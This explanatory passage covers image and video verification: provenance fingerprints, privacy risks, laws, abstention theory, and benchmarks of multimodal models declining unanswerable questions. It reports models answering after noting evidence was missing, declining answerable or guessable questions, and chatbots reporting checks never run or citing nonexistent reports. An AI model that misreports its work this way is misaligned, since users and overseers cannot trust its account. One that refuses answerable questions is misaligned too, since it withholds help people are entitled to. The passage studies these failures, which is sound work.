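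If the program cannot read the watermark, it can search the database for a similar fingerprint, much as a reverse image search does. The fingerprint is a short code that, unlike the hash in an ordinary credential, changes little when somebody compresses or resizes the picture.

Tolerance for small changes has a cost. Suppose a fingerprint has 64 bits and the program accepts a match with up to eight bits different. For two random fingerprints, the chance of a match is:

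(number of ways to change 0 to 8 of 64 bits) / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

At that rate, about one search in four of a database of a billion random fingerprints would match an unrelated picture. Real pictures are not random, so similar views of the same street could match more often. Attackers can also design a picture to match somebody else's record. A longer fingerprint or a stricter matching limit would reduce false matches but could miss more edited copies.

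A correct match also doesn't show whether somebody changed the picture after signing. If someone edited the Kelderby photo to make the water look higher, the altered version might still lead to the original record. The checker would need to compare the two pictures, which is possible only if the database also stores a usable copy of the original.

Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* describes the system's implementation as partial and dependent on the platform. It reports that, as of April 2026, people viewing a picture on Instagram or X could not in practice verify its provenance, even if the photographer's camera had signed the picture.

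### Records that can expose a source

A record that survives copying can also reveal information the photographer wanted to keep private. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) quotes an example from a report by the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker enters her name and email address when she installs an editing program. By default, the program adds her account details to the credential of every file she exports. Months later, she films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the footage anonymously to a press freedom group, unaware that the file includes her name.

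Leaving a photographer's name out of a credential doesn't fully protect their privacy. According to WITNESS, someone who collects many credentials could work out a photographer's movements by comparing the locations, times and device identifiers they contain. A program that retrieves a record from an online database may also reveal who is checking which picture. Governments could go further and require journalists to register their identity before publishing with a credential, and C2PA's rules wouldn't prevent this.

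WITNESS generally supports provenance technology. Gregory recalls that the group began building its own tools for verified capture about fifteen years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria as false. WITNESS objects to systems that reveal identity by default or without a clear explanation. Lynch and Hanna describe Google's certificates as "private-by-design", and Apple uses the same signature for every reference image, but neither measure would stop an editing program from adding a name later.

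Because of these risks, people filming soldiers or an abusive employer may have good reason to remove the provenance record, and a verifier should consider this when judging unsigned footage. A newsroom that required credentials would reject some of its most vulnerable sources, and a forger with a compromised phone could still meet the requirement.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to put machine-readable marks in their output. Those who use such systems to make deepfakes must disclose that the media are artificial. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that both duties generally apply from 2 August 2026, with four more months for systems already on the market. They ran their upload test during those extra months, so it doesn't show how well companies comply now that the period has ended.

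The disclosure duty exempts people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, which could include many social media users. Platforms come under another law, the Digital Services Act, which requires very large ones to reduce serious risks to elections, public safety and other interests. It lists clear labels on deepfakes as one possible measure but doesn't specifically require platforms to preserve Content Credentials.

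California set the same August start date for developers of large generative systems, but it addresses the platforms more directly. A further law, AB 853, which the governor signed in October 2025, covers large online platforms from 1 January 2027. It will require them to make provenance information "conspicuously available", as The Washington Post quotes it. As signed, the law also bars them from knowingly stripping standard provenance data where keeping it is technically feasible.

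Such laws could make a missing credential more informative. In the earlier example, 70% of generated images arrived without one. If marking rules and better preservation cut that to 20%, while 95% of camera photos still arrived without one, a missing credential would favour "camera photo" by 4.75 to 1. That ratio would apply to images from people who leave the marks alone. It would overstate the evidence that a suspicious picture is a camera photo, because its maker may have used an unmarked tool or removed the record.

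## When should a verifier decline to give a verdict?

Missing credentials, empty searches and detector scores often leave a verifier with a probability rather than proof. Suppose the available evidence leaves a 40% chance that the Kelderby video is fake. In cases like this, answering "real" would be wrong 40% of the time, and answering "fake" would be wrong 60% of the time. The verifier can also abstain, which means declining to give a verdict because the evidence does not settle the claim. The right choice depends on how much harm would come from each mistake and from leaving the question unanswered.

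### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition, described the best rule for making this choice. The verifier picks the answer with the lowest expected loss, but abstains if abstaining has a lower expected loss than that answer.

Suppose calling a fake real costs 10 units, calling a real recording fake costs 4, and abstaining costs 2. Correct answers cost nothing. If *p* is the probability that the video is fake, the expected costs are:

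- "real": 10*p*
- "fake": 4(1 − *p*)
- abstaining: 2

If *p* is the probability that the image or video is fake, answering "real" has a lower expected loss than abstaining when 10*p* < 2, or *p* is below 20%. Answering "fake" has a lower expected loss than abstaining when 4(1 − *p*) < 2, or *p* is above 50%. Between those limits, the verifier should abstain. At 40%, for example, the expected loss is 4 for "real", 2.4 for "fake" and 2 for abstaining.

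A verifier that had to choose between "real" and "fake" would switch verdicts at about 29%, where both verdicts have an expected loss of about 2.9. If abstaining had a higher loss than that, it would never be the best choice.

The harm from a mistake depends on who is asking. If a resident beside the river stays at home because a chatbot called real flood footage fake, the harm might be 100 units instead of 4. The verifier should then say "fake" only if the probability that the footage is fake is above 98%. The harm from abstaining depends on what happens next. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) points out that if somebody else decides the case, the quality of that decision counts too. Sending the video to a fact-checker takes some of the checker's time, but leaving the user to judge the post alone may do more harm.

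Many organisations can't put numbers on these harms. They could instead set a maximum error rate and answer as many questions as possible within it, or fix the share of questions they must answer and make as few errors as possible. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that all three approaches lead to the same strategy, which is to answer the cases with the lowest expected loss and decline those above a threshold that depends on the approach.

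### Checking again before abstaining

Now suppose the verifier can run one more check, such as asking the uploader for the original file. It costs 0.5 and settles the matter half the time. If it fails, the probability stays at 40% and the verifier abstains. The expected cost is:

0.5 + (0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 2) = 1.5

That is less than the 2 units for abstaining immediately, so the verifier should check first. More generally, if a check costs *k* and settles the matter with probability *q*, and the cheapest option without it costs *m*, the check is worthwhile when

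*k* < *qm*

In this example *m* has to be above 1, which is true whenever the probability of a fake is between 10% and 75%. The check is therefore worth running even in some cases where the verifier could already justify a verdict. At 15%, calling the video real straight away would cost 1.5, while checking first would cost 1.25. (This assumes that a failed check leaves the probability unchanged. An uploader who refuses to send the file may have given the verifier a reason for suspicion.)

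*MiniVer-V* (2026) describes a system for short videos that takes a similar approach. It adds pieces of evidence from the video and outside sources until it has enough for a verdict. If it runs out of evidence first, it returns "insufficient".

A check is worth running only if it could settle something, so the verifier needs to know what is causing the uncertainty. A crop from the original may make a shop sign legible, and the river gauge readings may be published tomorrow. But if the uploader has deleted the account, nobody else filmed the street and no original file survives, the verifier may never learn who made the video. More evidence would not settle a vague claim either. If water came over a flood wall that stayed standing, people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the wall "failed".

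Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, make a related distinction for AI models. Some errors come from a weak model or too little data, and a better model could avoid them. Others are "irreducible" because the same input can have different correct answers. The Kelderby photo, posted with the words "this morning" in 2019 and again in 2026, is such a case for a model that receives only the picture and caption. A verifier could tell the two posts apart by searching, so the uncertainty is irreducible only for one that cannot search.

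### The trade-off between coverage and errors

A verifier that abstains needs two scores. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define coverage as the share of cases that a program answers, and risk as its average loss on those cases. If every mistake counts equally, risk is simply the error rate:

coverage = cases answered / all cases

error rate = wrong answers / cases answered

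Neither number means much alone, because a program can avoid all errors by declining every case. A risk-coverage curve shows the error rate at each level of coverage. The table gives points on the curve for an invented program that ranks 100 pictures by its confidence and answers the highest-ranked first.

| Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate | Error rate with perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
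| 20% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 1 | 2.5% | 0% |
| 60% | 3 | 5% | 0% |
| 80% | 8 | 10% | 0% |
| 90% | 12 | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| 100% | 16 | 16% | 16% |

To keep its error rate at 5%, this program must decline 40 pictures. If it ranked its answers perfectly, all 84 correct answers would come before the 16 mistakes, so it could answer for 84 pictures without an error. The difference between the last two columns comes entirely from the program ranking some wrong answers above correct ones.

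Abstaining can also bring no benefit. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tested a fact-checking program on 95 written claims and allowed it to answer "uncertain". It gave a verdict on 89 claims and got 97.8% of those right. A simpler program that used the same language model with web search gave a verdict on all 95 and got 97.9% right. That is two wrong verdicts for each program, so the six abstentions did not reduce the number of errors. The test was small and easy, since the model got 96.8% right without any search.

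### Why the probabilities have to be right

The thresholds of 20% and 50% depend on the verifier's probabilities being calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 15% of the videos it rates 15% likely to be fake are fake. If 40% of them are fake, the verifier will still call them all real, for an average loss of 4, twice the loss from abstaining. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

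Small errors in a probability estimate often do no harm. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that the rule depends only on which side of a threshold the probability falls. For example, a verifier that puts the probability that an image is fake at 5% and one that puts it at 12% would both answer "real".

A program can also have a useful risk-coverage curve without being calibrated. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) proves that raising the confidence threshold never increases the risk as long as expected loss never rises with confidence. The program in the table could report 99% confidence in everything it now rates at 80%, and 95% in everything it rates at 70%, and its curve would stay the same. With enough labelled past cases, its operator could use the curve to find the threshold for a 5% error rate.

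Calibration can't repair a bad ranking of cases by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot found that simply rescaling a model's confidence rarely changes which cases it answers. If a program is more confident about a convincing fake than about a blurry genuine video, it needs better evidence or a better way of estimating its own errors.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that limit how often a program is wrong, even if its confidence scores are not calibrated. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) explains how to use it for abstention. For each label, "real" and "fake", the program measures how strange a new picture would be with that label, compared with past examples whose labels are known. It then calculates a *p*-value for the label, as SynthID's decoder does with watermark scores. The *p*-value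 is the share of examples, counting the new picture, that are at least as strange as the new picture. The program keeps every label whose *p*-value is above a chosen limit ε. If ε is 5%, the remaining labels will include the correct one 95% of the time.

The program gives a verdict only if exactly one label remains. If both remain, the picture is ambiguous, and if neither does, it is unlike the past examples under either label. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls these two reasons for abstaining ambiguity and novelty.

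The 5% limit does not apply directly to the verdicts that users receive. Keeping both labels is never an error, and keeping neither always is, so the error rate among the verdicts is:

(ε − share with no label) / share with one label

Suppose 1% of pictures get no label, 40% get one and 59% get both. The error rate among the verdicts is then (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.40, or 10%, twice the operator's 5% limit. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues report that earlier papers used incorrect formulas for this rate.

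The guarantee also assumes that the past examples and the new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. This assumption is less likely to hold for breaking news. A disaster brings scenes that were rare in the examples, people may use a new image generator, and the share of fakes can change within hours.

A change in the share of fakes can by itself make a verifier's verdicts less reliable. Suppose a program gives the verdict "real" to 60% of genuine pictures and 10% of fakes. If 10% of the pictures are fake, about 2% of its "real" verdicts are wrong. If 60% are fake during a major news event, 20% of those verdicts are wrong. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the conformal guarantee failed in tests when either the kinds of images or the mix of labels changed.

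The program might not abstain more often when this happens. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026), a paper on identifying which AI model wrote a text, warns that an unfamiliar example can still receive a single wrong label. Recalibrating on recent examples would help, but few pictures have reliable labels in the first hours of an event.

Extra checks can also break the guarantee. In *Look Again Before You Abstain*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a small multimodal model judge claims about photographs, such as "there is a kite", half of which were false. To keep the error rate at 5%, the model had to decline to judge 82% of the claims. They then let the model examine enlarged crops and used its highest score. With the score threshold unchanged, the error rate exceeded 5% in all 300 trials, because the crops also gave false claims more chances to score well. Trying one detector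 after another until one classifies a picture as real creates the same problem.

Setting the threshold on the scores obtained after cropping restored the guarantee. With a 10% limit on errors, the model could answer 32% of the claims if it took a second look at borderline cases, compared with 23% if it could only abstain on them. At the stricter 5% limit, the second look did not increase coverage. It also did not help with counting or colours, which the model could barely judge.

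### When a search finds nothing

Verifiers sometimes reason that a picture must be fake because no news outlet has published it. GPT-5 did this with a genuine Reuters photo from Gaza. How strongly an empty search suggests a fake depends on how often the same search would have found a genuine picture of that kind:

likelihood ratio for "fake" = P(no match | fake) / P(no match | genuine)

Suppose that for 99% of fakes, the search finds no reputable outlet presenting the picture as genuine. The table assumes a 40% starting probability that a picture is fake and shows what an empty result would mean for three genuine pictures. The search rates are invented.

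| Picture and search | Chance of finding it if genuine | Likelihood ratio for "fake" | New probability of a fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident's video, ten minutes after upload | 2% | 0.99 / 0.98 = 1.01 | 40% |
| News agency photo, a week later | 90% | 0.99 / 0.10 = 9.9 | 87% |
| The same photo, with a search that misses half the published copies | 45% | 0.99 / 0.55 = 1.8 | 55% |

The empty search provides almost no evidence about the resident's video, so the verifier should still abstain or check further. A good search would justify calling the agency photo fake under the penalties in the earlier example. The weaker search would barely justify that verdict, and at 55% another check is still worth 0.5 units.

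An operator can estimate how often the search finds a genuine picture by running it on known genuine pictures of the same kind and age. Repeating the search later can also help, because a real flood will usually leave more traces online by the next day. Separately, finding no older copy slightly supports the claim that the video is new.

### Abstaining and hedging

A hedge is a verdict in cautious words, such as "this appears to be authentic". If the user then shares a fake, the harm may be as great as if the verifier had said "real". At a 40% probability of a fake, the hedge would still have an expected harm of 4. Abstaining gives the user no verdict to act on.

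A calibrated probability can be more useful than either giving a verdict or declining to give one. Users who are told that a video has a 40% chance of being fake can weigh the risks themselves. The scoring in VERITAS rewards calibrated probabilities because it penalises overconfidence.

A verifier can also abstain on one part of a claim and still give a verdict on another. An older copy of the Kelderby video would refute the date in the caption, even if nobody could tell whether the flood wall had failed.

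Some apparent abstentions are unrelated to the strength of the evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examined ten language models whose verdicts had to pass automatic rules linking each verdict to a passage of evidence. In 27 cases, a model's verdict contradicted its own reading of every passage. Following the passages would have given the correct answer in 19 of them, but the system recorded "not enough information". Overall, the rules removed a correct verdict more than twice as often as they produced one. The rules let readers trace a verdict to its evidence, but the operator has to record the verdict before and after they apply to find out why the system abstained.

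## Do current models decline when the evidence is missing?

Most multimodal models will answer a question about a picture or video even when the answer isn't in it. They decline far more often when the prompt explicitly allows it, but many then also decline questions they could have answered. Several research teams measured both errors in 2026, mostly with questions about everyday scenes rather than news claims.

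### Videos that don't show the answer

For a test named ClueProbe, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, collected 1,721 questions about 598 silent clips of people doing everyday tasks. Annotators sorted the questions by how much of the answer the clip shows:

- 661 are answerable, because the clip settles them.
- 429 are guessable. The answer isn't visible, but something in the clip narrows it down. In one clip, a worker scrapes a patch of floor beside finished flooring, and the question is what work comes next.
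- 631 are unanswerable, because nothing visible bears on them. One clip starts with a man already at his desk, and the question is what he did before.

A good model would give a definite answer to an answerable question, make a hedged guess at a guessable one and decline an unanswerable one. Ten models received every question twice, once with a plain prompt for a brief answer and once with a prompt that also allowed a guess or a refusal. The table shows six of the models.

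| Model | Unanswerable: declined, plain prompt | Unanswerable: declined, three options | Guessable: sound guess, plain prompt | Guessable: sound guess, three options | Guessable: declined, three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 47.9% | 78.0% | 3.3% | 49.8% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39.4% | 86.2% | 2.1% | 24.3% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 23.4% | 77.8% | 1.6% | 21.3% | 23.8% |
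| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10.6% | 86.8% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 51.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 5.0% | 32.6% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 3.2% | 87.8% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 59.7% |

Offering three options mostly made the models refuse more. Models that declined more of the unanswerable questions also tended to decline more of the guessable ones, and so withheld useful clues.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated how much a user could learn about the evidence from the form of a response:

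evidence sensitivity = 100 × *I*(*L*; *R*) / *H*(*L*)

Here *L* is the question's level (answerable, guessable or unanswerable) and *R* is the type of response. *H*(*L*) is the uncertainty about the level, and *I*(*L*; *R*) is how much knowing *R* reduces that uncertainty. A model that always responds the same way scores 0, and one that matches every response to the question's level scores 100. Answering all the answerable questions and declining the rest would score 61.6. No model scored above 18.2 with the plain prompt. GPT-6.1 Terra had the best score with three options, 44.9.

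Poor visual perception doesn't explain these results. Without the video, the models' accuracy on answerable questions fell from 83–98% to 24–42%, so they were using what the clips showed. With the plain prompt, they reached the answer supported by the clue on an average of 77% of guessable questions, but they presented it as a guess in only 1% of cases.

The researchers then changed one input at a time. With the plain prompt, GPT-6.1 Terra declined 73% of questions about a blank clip, 59% about a clip from a different video, and 40% of a sample of unanswerable questions about ordinary clips. Gemini 3.8 Flash also declined least often on ordinary clips, at 27%, compared with 43% for blank clips and 67% for clips from a different video. Tests that use blank or mismatched images, such as the one by Ahmed and colleagues, can therefore make a model look more cautious than it would be with a real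 photo that lacks the answer.

The wording of a question affected the models' responses when it supplied an answer. When an unanswerable question suggested a wrong answer, such as "Is it an accordion?", three open models accepted it in 19% to 73% of cases, and the two commercial models in 6% and 11%. Claiming that the video clearly showed the answer, without suggesting one, had little effect. News captions also supply answers, because they name a place, a date and often a cause.

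Every model also declined unanswerable questions about causes less often than other unanswerable questions, by 3 to 61 percentage points. The claim that the water in Kelderby came from the river is about a cause, and a model might well accept it because rivers often cause floods.

### Hidden objects and misleading angles

*Seeing Isn't Knowing* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight slightly older models on multiple-choice questions about computer-generated rooms. For some questions, the researchers hid an object behind furniture so that less than 5% of it was visible, then asked about the object's position, distance or size. The correct choice for these was "cannot determine". The other questions were about objects in full or partial view and could be answered.

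No model got more than 55% right on both the answerable and the unanswerable questions. Gemini 3.0 Flash came closest, with 63.3% and 51.4%. GPT-4o declined 63.6% of the unanswerable questions but got only 43.7% of the answerable ones right. GPT-5-mini got 66.2% of the answerable ones right but declined only 8.4% of the unanswerable ones.

Another 627 questions asked which of two objects was larger, or whether they were the same size, when the camera angle gave a false impression of their sizes. Seven of the eight models followed the false impression in 55% to 68% of cases. A careful viewer can sometimes correct for perspective, so these questions are not strictly unanswerable, but a different view would help. When asked to pick the most useful of five views, GPT-5.4 succeeded 70.9% of the time. When it first had to decide whether it needed another view, it succeeded 28.5% of the time, even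 though a correct size judgement from the original view also counted as a success.

### Missing background facts

*MMOOC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes questions closer to what a news caption asserts. It uses "out-of-context" for a question that cannot be answered from the picture and general knowledge. Misinformation research uses the same term for miscaptioned media, but a high MMOOC score does not show that a model can spot a false caption.

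The dataset has over 41,000 image-question pairs. One of its five categories of unanswerable questions covers missing background, such as who is in the picture, or where and when it was taken. The dataset also includes answerable questions with a distraction, such as a false premise that doesn't affect the answer. These catch models that refuse whenever something looks odd.

The table gives scores out of 100 for open-ended questions. Each score combines the model's rate of correct responses with a rating of its reasoning by three other models. The last column averages the three answerable categories.

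| Model | Declining when background is missing | Answering despite a distraction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 80.0 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o | 57.8 | 73.2 |
| o1 | 53.8 | 70.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.5 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 41.5 | 83.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.3 | 45.4 |

A small open model, Gemma 4, did better on both measures than several larger commercial ones. But the ranking is not entirely fair, because GPT-4o and o1 helped write the questions and filter out unclear ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73 to 88 on the yes/no versions of the answerable questions, so its low score here may be due more to the format of its answers than to excessive caution.

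Among the answerable open-ended questions, 17 of the 18 models did worst on multi-part questions where the picture supported only some of the parts. Most claims about news pictures also have several parts.

### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

A model may say that a question is unanswerable when asked whether it can be answered, yet answer it when asked directly. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tested this with 300 questions about unedited photographs, half of them unanswerable. When asked the questions directly, eight open models declined 11.4% of the unanswerable ones on average, and three commercial models declined 16.3%. When asked whether the picture contained enough information, the open models correctly said no for 78.0% of the unanswerable questions, and the commercial models for 94.9%. The commercial models also said no for 31.6% of the answerable questions,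 so part of their high score came from general caution.

He and Chen then looked for a trace of missing evidence inside the models. They recorded the hidden state, a long list of numbers inside the network, just before the model began its response. They averaged these lists separately for answerable and unanswerable questions and calculated the direction *d* from the unanswerable average to the answerable one. A new question with hidden state *h* then received the score

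*z* = (*h* − *c*) · *d* / σ

where *c* is the midpoint between the averages and σ sets the scale. A positive score places the question on the answerable side.

In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, an answerable question got a higher score than an unanswerable one about 90% of the time when the model was simply answering, and 92% of the time when the researchers asked it to judge answerability. The information was therefore present in both cases, but it rarely changed the direct answer. This doesn't show that the model had anything like conscious doubt, and a 3-billion-parameter model may differ from the leading ones.

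The spatial tests suggest that some failures have another cause. Zhang, Wang and colleagues searched the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and could easily recover which object looked larger in the picture. They could barely recover which one was larger in the room, so the model had little correct information about actual size to act on.

Newer models sometimes acknowledge that they haven't seen the evidence. In *Seeking in Space*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had 23 models explore photographed rooms for up to 40 steps, choosing where to move at each step. In 37.4% of its explorations, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that it had never seen an object and then answered anyway. One of its notes read "table never seen, so Q2 and Q3 are guesses". The instructions allowed it to decline unanswerable questions, but it declined none of them, while GPT-6.1 Terra declined 84.1%.

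### Why models answer too often

The scoring in that test favoured Claude's approach. A correct answer earned credit, while a wrong answer and a refusal to answer an answerable question both earned nothing. Suppose a guess has probability *p* of being right and a wrong answer costs *c* points. Guessing then has a higher expected score than declining whenever

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c* > 0, or *p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

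If wrong answers carry no penalty, any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. If a wrong answer loses two points, a guess is worth making only if it has more than a two-in-three chance of being right.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 74.0, while GPT-6.1 Terra scored 55.1. Terra was right more often when it did answer (87.1% compared with 79.2%), but it declined 39% of the answerable questions. If every wrong answer had cost one point, the two models would have scored about 48 and 47. At two points per wrong answer, Terra would have led by about 38 to 22. (These estimates treat partial credit on distance questions as a share of fully correct answers, and assume that neither model would have changed its behaviour.)

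Training may create the same incentive. He and Chen suggest that training mostly rewards helpful, informative answers, so a model is likely to give one even if its hidden state indicates a gap. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about training and evaluation. Neither team tested this explanation by training one model with the usual rewards and another without them.

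### Training models to guess or decline

ClueProbe ran a controlled training experiment, though it started from a finished model, Qwen3-VL-8B. It trained two copies on the same 546 questions. Their training differed only on the 147 guessable questions, where one copy learned to refuse and the other learned to give a guess with its reason, in the form "Probably X, because C."

With three options available, the copy trained to guess made a sound guess on 40.4% of the guessable test questions, up from 1.6%, and still declined about 87% of the unanswerable ones. The copy trained to refuse declined 99.2% of the unanswerable questions, but also 91.6% of the guessable ones and 15.7% of the answerable ones. So few examples are very unlikely to have improved the model's vision, and the researchers had left its vision encoder unchanged, so the original model probably lacked practice in guessing more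 than the ability to guess.

The improvement depended on the prompt. With the plain prompt, which is closer to how people use chatbots, the copy trained to guess made sound guesses only 11.7% of the time. Training on both prompts raised that to 37.9%, but the model then declined 63.5% of questions about blank videos, down from 99.5% before any training.

He and Chen trained models to choose between answering and abstaining before writing anything else. Their method, Rep2Act, combines the model's own probabilities for the two choices with the output of a classifier applied to its hidden state. The rest of the response must then follow the decision. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the share of correct decisions rose from 56.7% to 86.3%. On two collections from other researchers, it rose only from 53.3% to 56.8% and from 50.6% to 55.4%. The model apparently learned much more about one kind of unanswerable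 question than about when to abstain in general.

### Steering a model's internal features

Hasanov and colleagues changed a model's behaviour without retraining it. Their method, Dr. No, uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the hidden state down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers found features that were more active when the model correctly abstained, and others that were more active when it correctly answered. While the model processes a new question, Dr. No adjusts its hidden state:

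new *h* = *h* + *g* × α × (*v*<sub>abstain</sub> − *v*<sub>answer</sub>)

The two *v* terms are the directions of those features, and α is the maximum strength. The gate *g*, between 0 and 1, makes the adjustment stronger when the abstention features are already active.

The effect on LLaVA 1.6, an older open model, was modest. On UNK-VQA, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions about images, the model declined 50.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 33.2%, while its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 37.5% to 31.5%. With an instruction to abstain when evidence was insufficient, it declined 93.8% of the unanswerable questions but answered only 6.1% of the answerable ones correctly.

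Dr. No helped most when the question didn't fit the image, or the answer choices didn't fit the question. It helped less when the image and question matched but the correct choice was missing. In those cases, simple checks of the model's confidence worked better. These results are discouraging for detecting miscaptioned photos, because a flood photo with a false date still shows the flood its caption describes.

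### Looking for more evidence

A model could also avoid some refusals by looking again. When Xu and colleagues limited the error rate of LLaVA-1.5, an older model, to 5%, it could judge only 18% of claims about objects. Under a strict guarantee that errors would stay within the limit, enlarged crops helped only when the limit was looser.

Xu and colleagues got somewhat better results when they used CLIP to crop the parts of the picture most likely to contain the object. In a version of the test without a strict guarantee, coverage rose from 19% to 22% at the 5% limit and from 28% to 37% at the 10% limit. They also tested claims from LLaVA-1.5's own picture descriptions, of which 20.6% were false. A second look raised the share of these claims that could be kept from 24% to 34% at the 10% limit. At the 5% limit, none could be kept, with or without a second look.

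Whether a second look helps also depends on how the picture is changed. For claims that one object was to the left of another, mirroring the picture made true claims false and false ones true. Comparing the model's probabilities before and after mirroring raised its AUC from 0.57, close to guessing, to 0.77. Turning pictures upside down did not work for "above" and "below", probably because the model had rarely encountered upside-down scenes.

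Leading models still search poorly on their own. In the rooms that Liu and colleagues used, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 74.0 with the views it chose and 85.6 with an ideal set of views. GPT-6.1 Terra scored 55.1 and 86.9. Claude models typically stopped after 11 to 17 of their 40 steps, often before they had found all the evidence. Terra used all its steps, but the test kept only the starting image and the eight most recent views available. Terra declined 71.1% of the questions whose evidence had appeared in earlier views that were no longer available. When a model declines a question about a long video, the evidence could likewise have been in the video but no longer in the model's input.

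### How far the results apply to news claims

These tests show that models often answer without enough visual evidence, but the percentages may not apply to news claims. The missing fact about a news picture is usually outside the file, where a chatbot with web search may be able to find it. A model that declined to date the Kelderby photo before trying a search would be a poor fact-checker, even though it would do well on MMOOC.

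Some unanswerable questions in these tests are also unlike those a fact-checker would ask. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) studies refusal in three small open models. Of its 900 test questions, 305 are subjective or philosophical, and only 222 depend on missing context. A model's refusal to give an opinion about a picture is weak evidence that it would decline to confirm the picture's date.

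Tests with real claims contain few cases in which abstaining is correct. In the shared task run by Cao and colleagues, the correct verdict was "not enough evidence" for only about 21 of the 352 test claims. The training and development sets add roughly 24 more, for about 45 out of 1,297. HUMANE's score of zero on those 21 test claims is hard to interpret, because a program that earns credit on 13% of such claims on average would score zero on a set of 21 about one time in 20.

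HUMANE may even have given the right verdict on some of those claims, since a correct verdict received no credit without enough of the annotators' evidence. On RW-Post, which has no such rule, GPT-4o-mini recognised fewer unproven claims when it had evidence, so extra evidence may make a model more likely to give a verdict even when that evidence doesn't settle the claim.

The labels are less certain for news than for household videos. Two ClueProbe annotators agreed on 57 of 60 questions, and the clips will not change. In a fact-checking dataset, "not enough evidence" means that the annotators could not find enough at the time. If a program finds a page they missed and correctly refutes the claim, the test will count its verdict as wrong.

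## What should a model say when it cannot reach a verdict?

Most tests of abstention check only whether a model declines to answer, so they give "I can't tell" as much credit as a careful explanation of what evidence is missing. Someone deciding whether to share a video needs that explanation.

### An explosion, twenty minutes old

Suppose an account posts a 90-second clip at 14:10. It shows a fireball above some storage tanks, and the caption reads "Drone just hit the fuel depot in Tarnmouth", an invented port. At 14:30, somebody asks a chatbot whether this is real. The chatbot's system takes one frame a second and drops the sound. The file has no Content Credential, and a reverse image search finds no earlier copy. A good answer might read:

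> **As of 14:30, this post is neither confirmed nor debunked.** The clip probably shows the Tarnmouth fuel depot, because the five tanks and the striped chimney match a 2025 street photo (linked). That match is the best evidence for the post, but there isn't enough evidence yet to tell whether the clip is genuine, whether it is from today or what caused the explosion. I checked 90 of about 2,700 frames and found no obvious fault, but a good fake might not have one either. A reverse image search with three of the frames found no older copy but could have missed one. Only the caption supports the claim of a drone strike. The frames show no drone, though one could have crossed the picture between two of them. The best evidence against the post is that one search for news and posts about an explosion in Tarnmouth found only copies of this clip, though people across the town should have heard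 the blast. The file has no Content Credential. I could not check the sound or the other frames, which the system did not supply, or the account's earlier posts, which require a login. A fire service statement about the explosion and its cause, and a second video from another position to compare with this one, would settle the question. It would be worth asking again at about 15:30. Anyone near the depot should follow the emergency services' advice without waiting for the video to be verified.

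The answer gives a separate finding for each part of the claim because the evidence for each part differs. The tanks can identify the depot but not the date, and knowing the depot and date would not reveal a drone. A drone visible for 0.3 seconds would fall between the sampled frames 70% of the time.

Listing what the system did not check can also point to a useful next step. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if the view puts the camera 1.7 kilometres from the depot, the bang should come about five seconds after the flash. A bang that came with the flash would suggest that somebody had added the sound or generated the clip. If the chatbot sees only one frame a second, the flash could have happened up to a second before the frame that first shows it, which could put the distance estimate off by about 340 metres. The chatbot would therefore need the soundtrack and more frames from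 around the flash.

The "Checked" line is useful only if it is true, and chatbots sometimes report checks they never ran. The app already records every search and program it runs, so it could write that line from the record and leave the model to interpret the results.

A false verdict on the same clip might read: "Yes, this appears to be real footage of the drone strike in Tarnmouth. The black smoke is consistent with burning fuel, and multiple reports confirm the attack." The smoke would look much the same in an old video or a good fake, and the reports don't exist.

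Vague references to reports are common. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, examined Grok's replies to people who asked whether posts on X were true. Only 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches. Grok declined to judge just 2.1% of 24,439 posts. (Most requests concerned a factual statement, and only about 5% asked whether an image or video was authentic.)

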